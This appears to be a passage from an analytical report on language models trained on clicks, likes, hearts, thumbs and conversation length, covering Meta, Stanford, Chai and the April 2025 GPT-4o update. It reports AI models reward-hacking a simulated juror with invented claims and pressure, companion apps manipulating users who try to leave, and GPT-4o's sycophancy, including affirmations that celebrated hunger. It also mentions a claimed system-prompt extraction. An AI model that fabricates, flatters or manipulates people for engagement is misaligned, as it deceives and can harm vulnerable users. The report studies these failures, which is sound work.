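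Advertisers had already tested different human-written texts with the same image and the same target audience. Meta turned these tests into about 7 million pairs and labelled the text with the higher click-through rate as the preferred one. A reward model learned from the pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula. It predicted the winner in only about 57% of new pairs. (Jung and An's much higher figure comes from pairs with clearly different click rates, so the two are not directly comparable.)

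Jiang and colleagues at Meta then trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to maximise this reward, minus the usual KL penalty and a length penalty, which they added because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long. Even with both penalties, the text became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain point while the reward kept rising. They therefore used a second reward model, trained on separate data, and a small number of human judgements to choose a version of the model from before the decline.

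In early 2024, Meta ran a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Half got AdLlama, and the other half got a model trained only to imitate selected advertisements. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 13%). Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their texts.

These results show that even a weak reward model can increase real clicks, but they do not show how the tone of the ads changed. More clicks could come from exaggerated promises or from a clearer description of the product. Some of the gain may also have come from the number of versions rather than better wording, since advertisers who supplied more versions gave Facebook's delivery system more to choose from. The comparison model was not neutral either, because its training examples included rewrites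 made under instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question".

Advertisers also decided which of AdLlama's suggestions the public saw. Many would presumably have rejected lurid text, and they probably liked the suggestions, since they created more versions of their advertisements with the model. This does not show what Facebook's users thought of the advertisements after clicking.

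### Can a click reward avoid clickbait?

A reward based only on clicks cannot measure a reader's disappointment with the article, though that disappointment may show up later, when people stop clicking. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's click-through rates fell as the site got older, and suggest that its headlines worked best while the style was new. Facebook had meanwhile changed its algorithm to show such headlines to fewer people. A reward model trained on old clicks would not reflect either change.

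Training on clicks doesn't always produce clickbait, because clickbait is rewarded only if it gets more clicks, and the promotional subject line at Nextdoor got fewer. Where clickbait does get more, the developer has to design the system to discourage it.

All the recent systems compare texts for the same article or product. This keeps a headline from getting credit for an interesting subject, but a misleading headline can still get more clicks than an accurate one.

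Nextdoor's rule that ChatGPT must copy from the post works well against invented claims and added superlatives. It cannot prevent omissions, as the unfinished sentence about the dog shows.

A developer could subtract from the reward for clickbait, as Meta did for length, provided that a program can detect it. Suppose a curiosity gap adds 0.20 to the click reward. A penalty of 0.25 for every headline that the detector flags would turn that advantage into a disadvantage of 0.05, and training would make such headlines rarer. But any kind of curiosity gap that the detector misses would keep its full advantage, so training would make that kind more common. People would need to check the detector regularly, because automated scorers can fail badly, as Xu and colleagues' did when it gave nonsense an almost perfect score.

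A developer could also reward something that happens after the click, such as a purchase or time spent reading or viewing. Jiang and colleagues say that purchases are the true goal of an advertisement, but they used clicks because purchases are much rarer, which makes the data too noisy. Reading or viewing time may be hard to predict from the text. When Jung and An trained their model on how long people watched short videos, it was right only about 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. Signals closer to what people value can be harder to learn from, which gives companies a practical reason to stay with clicks.

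Asking readers whether the article delivered what the headline promised would be a more direct measure, similar to the hindsight ratings in the shop experiment. It would cost more than counting clicks, and only some readers would answer.

Jiang and colleagues propose an easier step for future versions of their system, weighting the click-through rate by how likely advertisers are to select the text. That would add considered human judgement to the reward, but it would come from advertisers, who may dislike embarrassing text and still want clicks.

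## Models trained on simulated audiences: the Stanford experiment of 2025

Training on clicks requires a product with many users. Without one, developers can have another language model play the audience, as Liang and colleagues did for the customers in their shop experiment. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences to train models to write more successful sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. They then measured how often the text was false, populist or harmful, and most of these rates rose. They did not measure clickbait phrasing, so the evidence on tone is indirect or limited to a few printed examples.

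According to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, the paper's title goes back to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, who used Moloch, a god said to have demanded child sacrifice, as a symbol of races to the bottom. El and Zou worry that companies, candidates and influencers who compete for the same audience will all train their models this way and harm the public.

### The audience and the two training methods

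El and Zou, of Stanford University, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The source texts were descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon, biographies of political candidates, and news articles, with 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing in each task. The instructions already included the goal of attracting attention. One task was to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts", and the instructions for the other two similarly combined an ambitious goal with a caution.

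The model wrote two messages for each source text. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people, each with a short biography, who read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. The two example biographies describe film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. In the social media task, the choice stood for a like, but it was closer to a side-by-side rating than to a click because the simulated users had read both posts in full. They did not see the source text, so they could not check a number or a product claim.

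El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the simpler one, they trained the model to imitate only the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 people in the audience thought of the two messages. These comments may reveal that a customer liked one detail of a pitch and distrusted another, which a vote doesn't show. Neither method uses a separate reward model or a KL penalty, so this is not RLHF in the strict sense.

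Keeping the better of two messages also has a fairly limited effect. If a habit occurs in 2% of a model's messages, only about 4% of pairs contain it, so it can appear in no more than about 4% of the winners, even if the audience chooses it every time. One round of this training can therefore roughly double the frequency of a rare habit if the model imitates the winners exactly, whereas the idealised RLHF in the earlier example could increase it many times over.

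### What the models gained

El and Zou report the gains as excess win rates. The simulated audience compares a trained model with its untrained version, and the excess win rate is the trained model's share of the wins minus 50 percentage points. A value of +7.51 means the trained model won 57.51% of the comparisons.

| Model and method | Sales pitches | Campaign messages | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
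| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | +2.41 | +5.44 |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | +3.04 | +7.51 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | +4.16 | +2.82 |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | +4.87 | +2.43 |

Qwen barely improved at selling but clearly improved at writing posts, and Llama did best at sales. Text feedback had a small advantage on average. The abstract describes Llama's result as a 6.3% increase in sales, which is generous because every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products.

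### What happened to the misconduct measures

To look for misconduct, El and Zou gave GPT-4o each message with its source text and asked it a yes-or-no question. The table shows the percentage of test messages for which GPT-4o answered "yes".

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama before | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
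| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Harmful encouragement in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

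The most quoted result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales pitches rose 57.1% under rejection fine-tuning, which is about five more misleading pitches per thousand. A reader commenting on Language Log complained of "spurious precision" in such percentages, and the counts support the complaint. Llama's disinformation in posts fell from 7.78% to 6.64% under one training method and 5.53% under the other, although the simulated audience also liked its posts better.

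The abstract also combines results from different models. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share, which came from Llama, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, which both came from Qwen.

GPT-4o labelled a message as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source, even a correct one. An invented quotation without a number would not count. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's answers to each of the five questions against their own judgement on 20 examples and found good agreement for all but harmful encouragement, where GPT-4o missed four of ten cases. Twenty examples are too few to establish the error rate for something that occurs in one or two messages in a hundred.

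El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with a different audience of simulated people, each described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The trained models again won more often. Relative to the untrained models, populist rhetoric rose by 19.3% on average and misrepresentation by 18.0%. But disinformation in campaign messages did not change on average, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to nearly everyone, while the other kinds of misconduct may depend on worldviews that the demographic profiles leave out.

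The second run also gives a rough idea of how much these figures vary for reasons unrelated to the audience. Before training on feedback from either audience, Qwen's rate of disinformation in posts was 1.66% in the first run and 2.70% in the second. After text feedback it was 4.79% in both runs, so the increases of 188.6% and 77.4% differ only because the starting rates did. Llama's starting rate in the second run was 5.86%, only slightly above the 5.53% that looked like a marked improvement in the first.

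The rise in Qwen's invented numbers under text feedback is probably real, since it appeared twice, but it is less certain that the audience's taste caused all of it. At a starting rate of 1.66%, only about 3.3% of pairs would contain an invented number, so choosing winners could not by itself raise the rate to 4.79%. Sampling error might explain the excess, or learning to predict the audience's thoughts may have changed how Qwen used numbers. Fine-tuning can also make a small model less careful, whatever the audience prefers. A control model trained on randomly chosen posts would help to separate these explanations.

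Populist rhetoric is the more convincing case. Each increase is small enough to be due to chance, but the rate rose in all eight comparisons, across both models, both methods and both audiences.

### The tone of the printed examples

Of the five measures, populist rhetoric comes nearest to clickbait tone because it covers charged phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people". In one example, the untrained model described a candidate as a father of three and "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training by either method, the model described the candidate as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". This wording is emotionally charged, and a voter might well call it sensational, but it withholds no information and lacks the superlatives and cliffhangers of the egg answer.

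The social media example concerns a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The untrained model's post mentioned a "deadly explosion" that injured many people. After rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote of a "devastating blast" and gave the toll from the article, at least 78 dead and 180 injured, with an exclamation mark. After text feedback, it called the bombing "brutal" and put the death toll at 80. The trained models used stronger adjectives, but they also gave more information, including a toll that a clickbait writer would have been more likely to leave out.

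Pitches for a Garmin watch case changed in a similar way. The untrained model's pitch opened with protecting the watch and made no claim about the material. The trained models' pitches opened with "Upgrade your Garmin Fenix". They then praised "high-quality materials" or, with text feedback, a soft silicone that the product description never mentioned. The invented silicone makes the pitch more concrete. The vague praise of "high-quality materials" is closer to an exaggerated promise, though such praise is also common in advertising.

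El and Zou picked these excerpts to illustrate falsehood and populism, so they can't show how common any style was. If the pattern held more widely, the simulated audience rewarded emphasis and specific detail, some of it false. The untrained models were already writing for likes, so their posts may also have contained a fair amount of clickbait, which a before-and-after comparison would not reveal. Anyone with the test messages could count the curiosity gaps, superlatives and exclamation marks, which would test tone much better than the five measures do.

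### A simulated juror

A later experiment trained models harder and found much larger effects. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, to convict. After each turn, the juror gave a probability of conviction, and the prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in this probability. Training ran for 100 steps of reinforcement learning, whereas El and Zou used a single round of imitation.

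With a stubborn juror, who began at 10%, the average rise grew from 49 to 86 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for the 8-billion one. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also learned to press the juror with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which people would not normally say to a jury. Such lines target the number that set the reward, so this looks like a fairly pure case of reward hacking.

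Wei and colleagues also examined which persuasion strategies went with larger rises. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror's belief and false information were among the most successful, but logical argument did well too. The reward did not depend on which strategy the model used, so training could favor whichever worked and was easiest to find.

Telling the model which strategies were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Training it to recognise invented claims made it almost perfect at spotting them but barely changed its behaviour in court. Subtracting from the reward for each forbidden strategy worked better, cutting the number of such strategies by more than half. Most of that reduction was in coercive strategies, while distortions of fact were harder to remove. The penalised prosecutors were also much less persuasive than those trained on the juror's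 belief alone. Developers who want less clickbait probably can't rely on an instruction to "stay faithful" if training keeps rewarding something else.

As evidence about tone, this experiment has the same limitation as El and Zou's. One of the eleven forbidden strategies, false promises, overlaps with clickbait, but the large increases were in fabrication, distortion and pressure. Jurors have to listen to all three speeches, so the prosecutor has no reason to compete for clicks.

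### Simulated and real audiences

El and Zou checked one of their results against people. They recruited 40 participants online and showed them pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one written by the model before training and one after. The participants said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. After El and Zou removed two people who failed attention checks, the trained model's pitch won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The same model won 55.93% in the simulation.

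That is a close match, so the training's effect is probably not limited to GPT-4o mini. El and Zou somewhat overstated the statistical certainty by treating all 925 answers as independent, although up to 19 people judged each pair and each person judged about 25 pairs. The check also covered only sales pitches, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred the trained models' posts and campaign messages. Nor does it show whether they would have kept their preference after learning that a product had no silicone in it. El and Zou say that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims.

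Other evidence on simulated audiences is mixed. El and Zou cite work by Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments and found a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. But the untrained model in Jung and An's headline study overrated questions. Training on an audience with that bias would lead a model to write more questions than people want. El and Zou also suggest that a simulated audience may favour text resembling its own style. If so, a model could pick up the habits of GPT-4o mini while its developer believed it was learning what the public likes.

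A simulator trained on real reactions might avoid some of this. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built one from the logs of a Chinese short-video platform in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*. Given a user's last 150 videos and the user's responses, it predicts whether that user will like, share, save, dislike or comment on the next one. They then used the simulator to train a small recommendation model, with predicted star ratings as the reward. That model only chooses among existing items, so it has no tone to change. If a developer rewarded a writing model with such a simulator's predicted likes, the simulator would reproduce whatever tastes the platform's users had shown, including any taste for clickbait.

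## Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions

In 2025, Meta published an experiment that rewarded its chatbot for responses predicted to get a heart, a form of "like", from real users. The training made the chatbot more cheerful and affectionate, and users gave it more hearts. It also made the chatbot quicker to say goodbye, whereas a teaser is meant to keep the conversation going.

### Why Meta chose hearts

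In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot. Users can press and hold an answer to add a heart, but only about 0.1% of answers get one. The researchers still chose hearts over other user signals because Meta AI has enough users for even rare reactions to add up, a heart is clearly positive, and new users who gave more hearts were more likely to come back.

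To test this last point, they looked at which new users were active 8 to 14 days after their first day. An increase of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day heart rate was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how many messages users sent and how often they asked for images on the first day.

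This correlation can't show that a chatbot brings people back by earning more hearts, because people who already enjoy talking to a chatbot may give more hearts and return more often, whatever it writes. Ten percentage points is also far larger than the average of 0.1%, and the strongest training in the experiment added only about 0.03 points. Meta could have checked return visits directly in its A/B test, but Han and colleagues report no such figures and list retention as a signal to explore in future.

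### Turning hearts into a reward

Meta trained the reward model on a million answers, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. It raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough positive examples. The model estimated the probability that an answer would receive a heart. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time.

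Its scores were even better at comparing whole chatbots. Ten earlier versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, and their average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions Meta had seen when it tested those versions on users. Meta had not trained any of the ten directly for hearts, so the scores might not stay accurate once a model was trained to raise them.

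The reward model mostly picked up tone. Han and colleagues found it poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and expected it to be useful only for improving style. It was also never trained on two answers to the same prompt, so it could not easily separate the effect of the wording from that of the topic or the user's good mood. The researchers split up the pairs in a public dataset to test whether labels on single answers can replace comparisons, and accuracy fell by only 3%. But raters had made those labels by comparing two answers to one prompt, so the test left out the differences in topic and mood that affect hearts.

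Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. In all three, the reward for helpfulness, as predicted from annotators' comparisons, had a weight of 0.7, and the reward for safety had a weight of 0.3. The reward for hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one, while a KL penalty kept it near its starting point. Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions and counted the hearts each version received over about a million prompts.

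| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 19%. The interval for the larger gain is 19% to 37%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person may have sent several.

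Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a reward score has no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry formula can roughly convert a gap in scores into how often annotators would prefer one version to the other. A gap of 0.25 implies that they would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 implies about 52%. So users gave 28% more hearts to a chatbot that annotators would probably have found slightly less helpful.

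### The answers before and after

Han and colleagues call the new tone "more positive and bubbly". A sentiment classifier also rated it more positive, and the researchers noticed more exclamation marks. The answers' length hardly changed. The researchers print three pairs of answers, chosen because the version with a weight of 0.1 scored much higher than the version trained without hearts.

In the first pair, the user thanks the chatbot. The original chatbot answered, "No worries, take care! Have a wonderful rest of your day!" The one trained on heart reactions wished the user a "blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity" and added, "Keep smiling!" The original reply was already warm, so the training mainly made it more emotional.

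In the second, the user was having a bad day. Both versions replied with sympathy and an offer to talk, in almost the same words. The original ended with "What's on your mind?" The trained version dropped this question, added that "tough times are temporary" and introduced a list of support resources.

When the third user said hello, the original model asked how the user was and whether it could help. The trained version replied, "Hello! It was nice chatting with you", and wished the user a wonderful day. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking at a weight of 0.1, but this reply came from the version trained at that weight and looks like a clear case of it.

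The problem was more obvious at a weight of 0.3. The chatbot overused phrases like "bye, sending love!", and when one user kept typing gibberish, it said goodbye every time.

These answers have only one feature of clickbait tone, the emotional charge. None hints at withheld information or makes a promise like "the most incredible yolk you have ever tasted". The closest thing to an exaggerated claim is in a sample text that the reward model scored highly, which tells the user to "know you're loved". Both trained versions also asked about half as many questions at the end of their answers, such as whether the user needed more help. Han and colleagues did not count teasers, but a model that asks fewer ordinary follow-up questions is unlikely to produce them.

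The change is better described as excessive warmth, which can still be a way to keep users. Huang and colleagues count affectionate sign-offs after neutral questions as engagement hooks, along with phrases such as "I'm always here for you". When the chatbot said goodbye to the user typing gibberish, it promised to "be here if you need anything", which would probably count as a hook.

The farewells arose because people often give a heart as a closing gesture. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. Those goodbyes presumably came at the end of pleasant conversations, but the reward model could learn only that goodbyes and hearts go together. The separate sets of prompts may have made this worse, since the helpfulness reward apparently did not score the answers written to earn hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only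 when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

The word "bye" accounts for little of the increase in hearts, however. The share of answers containing it rose by about two percentage points at the higher weight. If each of those answers was twice as likely to get a heart, total hearts would rise by only about 2%, while Meta measured a 28% increase. Most of the extra hearts must have come from something else, probably the generally warmer tone. The gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where users may well have wanted that warmth.

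### Chatbots tuned for longer conversations

Developers can also reward a chatbot for keeping a conversation going, whereas a heart can reward a reply that ends it. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters and artificial friends, was early to reward continued conversation. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict how users would respond to a message. The app used best-of-N selection, as Nextdoor did, to show the highest-scoring of four candidate replies.

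One reward model predicted whether the user would keep chatting. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third predicted both together. A 30-day test compared the chatbot using each reward model with the same chatbot using none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
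| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations most did least to bring users back, much as Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content would suggest. Asking for a new reply is a small complaint, and avoiding such complaints seems to have done more to bring users back than prolonging each chat. Irvine and colleagues' paper has an "X" in place of some results, and its headline gain of up to 70% in conversation length is well above the 51% in its tables. They did not measure tone, so their test can't show whether the selected replies contained more cliffhangers.

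Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, examined which kinds of replies such signals favor. They trained several scorers on 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an experimental chatbot that Meta had put online. Each scorer picked the best of 20 candidate replies, and GPT-3.5 checked 200 of the chosen replies for various features.

When the scorer predicted whether the user would reply at all, 24.5% of the messages it chose were controversial and 12.5% were unfriendly, compared with 17% and 9% for the ordinary chatbot. When it predicted a joyful reply of at least five words, the shares were 8.5% and 6%. With only 200 messages, the increases under the first scorer could be due to chance, but the fall in controversial messages under the second is clearer. Pang and colleagues suggest that the first scorer favoured messages that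 provoked people into answering. People recruited to compare the messages preferred those chosen for joy to the ordinary chatbot's, but did not prefer those chosen to get any reply.

Provocation shares some of clickbait's emotional charge but doesn't need a curiosity gap. Selecting messages with the reply scorer also raised the share that asked for information from 32.5% to 47.5%. But selecting the candidates to which the chatbot assigned the highest probability gave 43%, so the reward for replies explains only a small part of that increase.

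Teasers would help a chatbot score well if it were trained on conversation length. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 messages after saying goodbye if the companion simply wished them a peaceful day, and 3.6 if it answered, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity helped explain why they stayed, but enjoyment did not.

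The researchers also said goodbye 200 times in each of five popular companion apps. In 37.4% of cases, the apps used emotional manipulation to try to keep the user from leaving, most often by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Appeals to the fear of missing out, including the "one more thing" kind, appeared in about 6%. Chai's app had the lowest overall rate, at 13.5%. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of this came from training on user signals rather than from instructions or the characters' fictional roles. Chai's chatbot had also presumably changed since 2023.

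A model trained on conversation length might find other ways to prolong a chat. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), messages from either side expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. The romantic messages may not have caused the extra length, since people who are falling for a chatbot would talk to it longer anyway. But a reward model trained on length could still learn the association, just as Meta's learned to associate goodbyes with hearts.

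### Meta's social characters

Meta's later work on chatbots for entertainment was more cautious with user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging. Meta also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

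Nie and colleagues considered such signals too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. They found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. They call this "ending bias" and link it to ChatGPT's trouble with sycophancy. The heart reactions had followed essentially the same pattern.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them. Some of the improvement came from new features such as generated images. The exception was the twelfth version, which reduced active users' use of the characters by 2.9%, even though the reward model for user conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning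 that the model is exploiting the reward model's errors.

The tone became more enthusiastic, and the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in the first version to 63% in the eighth. At some point, about 4% of replies contained "OMG" and 3% contained "mind blown". These resemble the stock phrases that Chakraborty and colleagues found in clickbait headlines, and they are closer to clickbait than anything in the heart experiment, although "OMG" may suit a fictional teenager. Meta regarded the repetition as a fault and reduced such phrases by 60%, partly by removing them from the training data. Nie and colleagues do not report how often replies used teasers or withheld information.

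They also found that the reward did not cause every change in style. In one experiment, they removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the model copying and then exaggerating the style of earlier messages in each conversation. Meta therefore began to clean up the prompt conversations as well as the reward model.

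## GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal, April 2025

In the best-known case of trouble with a user signal, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That reward probably helped to make the chatbot sycophantic, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that ChatGPT had started to write like a clickbait headline.

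One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The chatbot told other users that they were geniuses. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg case in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, writing that hunger "forges me anew".

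### What OpenAI changed and tested

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It described the training in a longer second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

OpenAI trains each update with several rewards at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed ChatGPT's memory of users and used fresher data, among other adjustments. In what it presented as an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The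 company did not say what the primary reward measured.

Changes that pass separate tests can still make flattery more common when combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.30 below a candid one, and each of three changes adds 0.12 to the flattering answer's score. With one change, the flattering answer is still 0.18 behind, and at a β of 0.1 training cuts its odds to about a sixth of what they were. With two changes, it is 0.06 behind and still becomes rarer. With all three, it is 0.06 ahead, and training multiplies its odds by about 1.8.

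Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged it. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Only the expert testers had doubts, and some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions.

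The A/B test was a weak check on this problem. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and usage patterns. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. It then promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even small updates. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback. This resembles the hindsight ratings in the shop experiment, but OpenAI did not explain how it would measure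 long-term satisfaction.

### Other explanations and later reporting

Some outsiders suspected the system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions used with the update, which included "Try to match the user's vibe". If the claim is right, some of the effusiveness may have come from an instruction rather than from training. OpenAI quickly changed the prompt, which shows that it expected instructions to help, but it named only changes to the training when it explained what went wrong.

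Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, warned that models tuned for praise become "suck-ups". VentureBeat reported that he saw the same risk at other companies. Commentators also suspected that A/B tests favour flattering versions of a model.

The New York Times reporting supports that suspicion. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. OpenAI released HH even though a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

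So user reactions influenced the outcome twice, first through the reward in training and then through the choice of version. Choosing among finished models can't create a habit that none of them has, but choosing a flattering one can undo the effect of more cautious training. The choice of version also let return visits affect ChatGPT's tone, even if no reward in training measured them.

The accounts conflict on whether OpenAI staff had identified sycophancy as a problem before the release. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged it, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but the employees' account makes it seem more likely that OpenAI chose to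 trust the numbers than that it missed the problem.

The same article gives a simpler cause than OpenAI's second post. It reports that staff who examined HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This account fits the company's first explanation but leaves out the interactions with memory and fresher data. Neither version compares models trained with and without the thumbs reward, which would show how much that reward contributed.

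There is also a reason to doubt that thumbs were the whole cause. The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were annoying in this way, but the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made GG flatter people. (OpenAI's posts leave room for doubt here, since the first describes thumbs as a regular part of its training and the second as something the April update introduced.)

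Another user signal is a plausible candidate. ChatGPT sometimes shows people two answers and asks which they prefer, and it did this millions of times a day. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices (*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reposted by Low (2025) as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. Yet the public liked them far more than expected, and one person described the increase in daily users as a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

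These are recollections by unnamed people, and the "wow" bump may have had other causes. But a model that became much more popular without getting better at science presumably improved in something else that people notice, such as tone. The reports also suggest that thumbs-up ratings aren't uniquely dangerous, since people who see two answers side by side can still choose the one that compliments them.

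### Flattery compared with clickbait

Part of GPT-4o's tone in April fits the broad definition of clickbait. "Genius" is a superlative that few messages deserve, and telling someone that a soggy cereal cafe has potential exaggerates the idea's merits. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, the flattery also grew out of users' immediate approval, as clickbait would.

The tone team's complaint that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going is the most direct link to clickbait. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't give an example. The team could have meant teasers, but ordinary questions or repeated offers of help would fit the complaint just as well.

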